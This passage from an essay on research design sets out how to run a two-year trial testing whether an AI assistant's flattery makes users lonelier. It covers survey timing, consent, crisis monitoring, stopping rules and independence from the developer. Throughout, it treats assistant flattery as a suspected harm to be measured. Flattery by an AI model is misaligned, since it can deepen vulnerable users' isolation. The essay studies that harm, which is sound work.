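months, or $-1/\ln s$ if both shares equal $s$. With a carry-over of 0.8, the best spacing is four and a half months. It falls to about six weeks if only half of a change survives each month, as may happen with mood, and rises to 19 months at 0.95, which might suit a skill. Perhaps surprisingly, the strength of the effect makes no difference to when it peaks. That is no longer true if loneliness also drives use.

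The formula assumes that the researchers have included every relevant cause and that the carry-over stays constant, neither of which is likely with a product that changes every few months. Dormann (2022), in *Start even Smaller, and then more Random*, has since criticised the definition behind the formula because the largest effect is not the easiest to detect. People's earlier scores predict their later ones better over short intervals, which leaves less noise. Dormann therefore recommends shorter intervals than the formula gives, varied at random. Dormann also noticed that studies of stress at work favoured intervals such as six months, one year and five years, apparently because they are round numbers.

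A short pilot can help researchers choose the spacing, but it can't usefully estimate the size of the effect. With 200 people, researchers could estimate a carry-over of 0.8 to within about 0.05, which puts the best spacing between three and a half and six months. But they could estimate the effect of reduced flattery only to within 0.28 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect the study is meant to detect.

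In a trial, participants keep their assigned assistant throughout, so the effect builds up and then levels off. If the ordinary assistant's flattery adds 0.02 standard deviations of loneliness a month, and 80% of any change carries over from one month to the next, the gap between the arms is 0.05 after three months, 0.07 after six, 0.09 after a year and nearly 0.10 after two. The main comparison therefore comes at the end, and the earlier surveys show how quickly the gap opened. The three-month survey also records harm before too many of the harmed participants have dropped out.

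Surveys at 12 and 24 months fall in the same season as the first survey, which matters because people may well be lonelier in January than in June. Each member's invitation goes out up to four weeks early or late, at random. This gives some of the variation that Dormann wants and helps reveal the immediate effect of an unannounced update.

Five surveys are enough to test for a pattern like the one in HomeNet, where depressive symptoms rose and then fell. *To advance sleep science, let's study change* recommends at least one more survey than the pattern requires, or at least three for a straight line and four for a single bend.

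None of these surveys would show what happens within a week. For that, researchers use a *measurement burst*, a short run of frequent surveys that they repeat after a long gap. *The Effects of Stress on Cognitive Aging, Physiology and Emotion (ESCAPE) Project* describes one of the most demanding examples. Adults in the Bronx answer up to five short surveys a day for 14 days, in each of four waves over three years, or up to 280 surveys per person. In a lighter version, described in *Using Network Science to Examine Temporal Relationships*, researchers gave 144 new university students five surveys four weeks apart and daily questions in five separate weeks. They chose these weeks at random but avoided the autumn holiday, when students' routines are unusual.

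In the assistant study, a random tenth of the panel (2,000 members) answers a two-minute survey every evening for a week at the start of the study, and again for a week after 6 and 24 months. Their answers could show whether people see fewer friends on days when they talk to the assistant more, and whether that link grows stronger over two years. Surveying only a tenth of the panel this often saves money and limits any effect of frequent questioning on people's answers to that group.

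Frequent surveys don't necessarily drive people away. *Short-term Frailty Index Fluctuations in Older Adults* reports on Austrians aged 70 and over who gave up to seven interviews, two weeks apart. A year later, 378 of the 426 came back for a second round. But only about half of those who returned stayed until the last interview of that round, so a round of frequent surveys should probably last a week rather than three months.

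### Protecting people for two years

The researchers should ask for consent again at each wave, with a plain summary of what they have collected so far, because someone who agrees to take part in January may feel differently after a divorce in October. Revealing that the study is about flattery would break the blinding, but the researchers can say at the outset that people will get different versions of the assistant and that a full explanation will follow. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week and explained the research at the end, when 93% said they had enjoyed it.

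Their participants could also press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation to end the session and alert the researchers. People pressed it only for technical problems, but that trial was far shorter. Over two years, a sample of 20,000 will almost certainly include people who become suicidal, whatever assistant they use. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* notes that suicidal thoughts can change considerably within a single day, so five surveys cannot replace continuous monitoring. The study needs a phone line that people can use at any time, and a clinician who calls the same day when an answer suggests danger. Both arms must get the same help, even if it works well enough to shrink the difference between them.

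The trial excludes people under 18, although they are the group many parents would most like to know about. A parent can consent on a child's behalf, but a 15-year-old may tell an assistant things their parents don't know, and researchers would have to decide in advance when to pass these on. It would be better to settle this in a separate, smaller study with clinicians in charge, young people's own agreement and fewer conversation records.

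An independent board should see the results by arm after each wave and have the power to stop the trial. It needs written stopping rules beforehand, because if it tested for a difference at the 5% level at all four follow-ups, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 19%. Many medical trials address this by stopping early for a benefit only if p is below 0.001.

The board should require less evidence to act on serious harm. Suppose 40 people with the ordinary assistant and 20 with the less flattering one have gone to hospital in a mental health crisis. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 100. The board should probably move everyone to the less flattering version and warn the developer, whose other users are all still using the ordinary one. It should also look at lonely users separately.

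*Preregistration* means publishing the plan before seeing the results. The researchers should register the groups, the main outcome, the smallest difference they care about and how they will treat missing answers. Some plans will become unworkable over two years of product updates. Changes are acceptable if the researchers date them, explain them and make them before looking at any results by arm.

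Researchers will find it hardest to stay independent of the developer, because only the developer can reduce the flattery in its product. Long and colleagues point out that universities and companies differ in their timelines and goals. A company might want to give everyone the less flattering version after six months, which would end the comparison. The contract should commit the company to maintaining both versions for two years unless the board intervenes. It should also let the researchers choose the outcomes and decide whether to publish, with a short deadline for the company to raise privacy concerns. Money from a public funder, or from several companies through an independent body, would be better than a direct grant from the developer. The researchers can check that the two versions differ by running their own test conversations on both.

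### One large panel or something cheaper?

The study requires about 67,000 completed surveys. At £10 each, the payments alone come to £670,000, before screening, staff and clinicians.

The same number of surveys would cover about 35 four-week trials, each with 1,000 people surveyed before and after. Because starting scores predict final scores so well over four weeks, each trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.10. Together, the trials could test 35 changes to an assistant and give developers results they could act on within months, which makes them a much better use of surveys for choosing between versions.

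But in the example above, the effect of flattery on loneliness is only 0.02 after a month, and a single trial would almost certainly miss it. If all 35 trials tested the same change and used the same questionnaire, their combined results could reveal it. They still could not show whether the effect would grow to 0.10 over the next two years or disappear. Small trials are also misleading if researchers publish only the significant results, so a funder should require them to publish all results.

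Adding questions to an existing national panel such as Understanding Society costs least. That panel has random samples, includes people who don't use AI and, most valuably, has answers from before its members started using it. But it has room for only a few questions on AI, its waves are a year apart and it doesn't assign members to use or avoid AI, so it could not show that an assistant had made anyone lonelier.

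Funders should pay for the added questions straight away, because each year of delay loses another set of answers from before people started using AI. Short trials that measure the same outcomes should come next. The 20,000-person study is worth running only if the change it tests has already shown some effect in those trials and the developer would treat lonely users differently depending on the result. Recruiting from national panels could reduce screening costs, but researchers would probably need panels from several countries to find 10,000 lonely users of one assistant.
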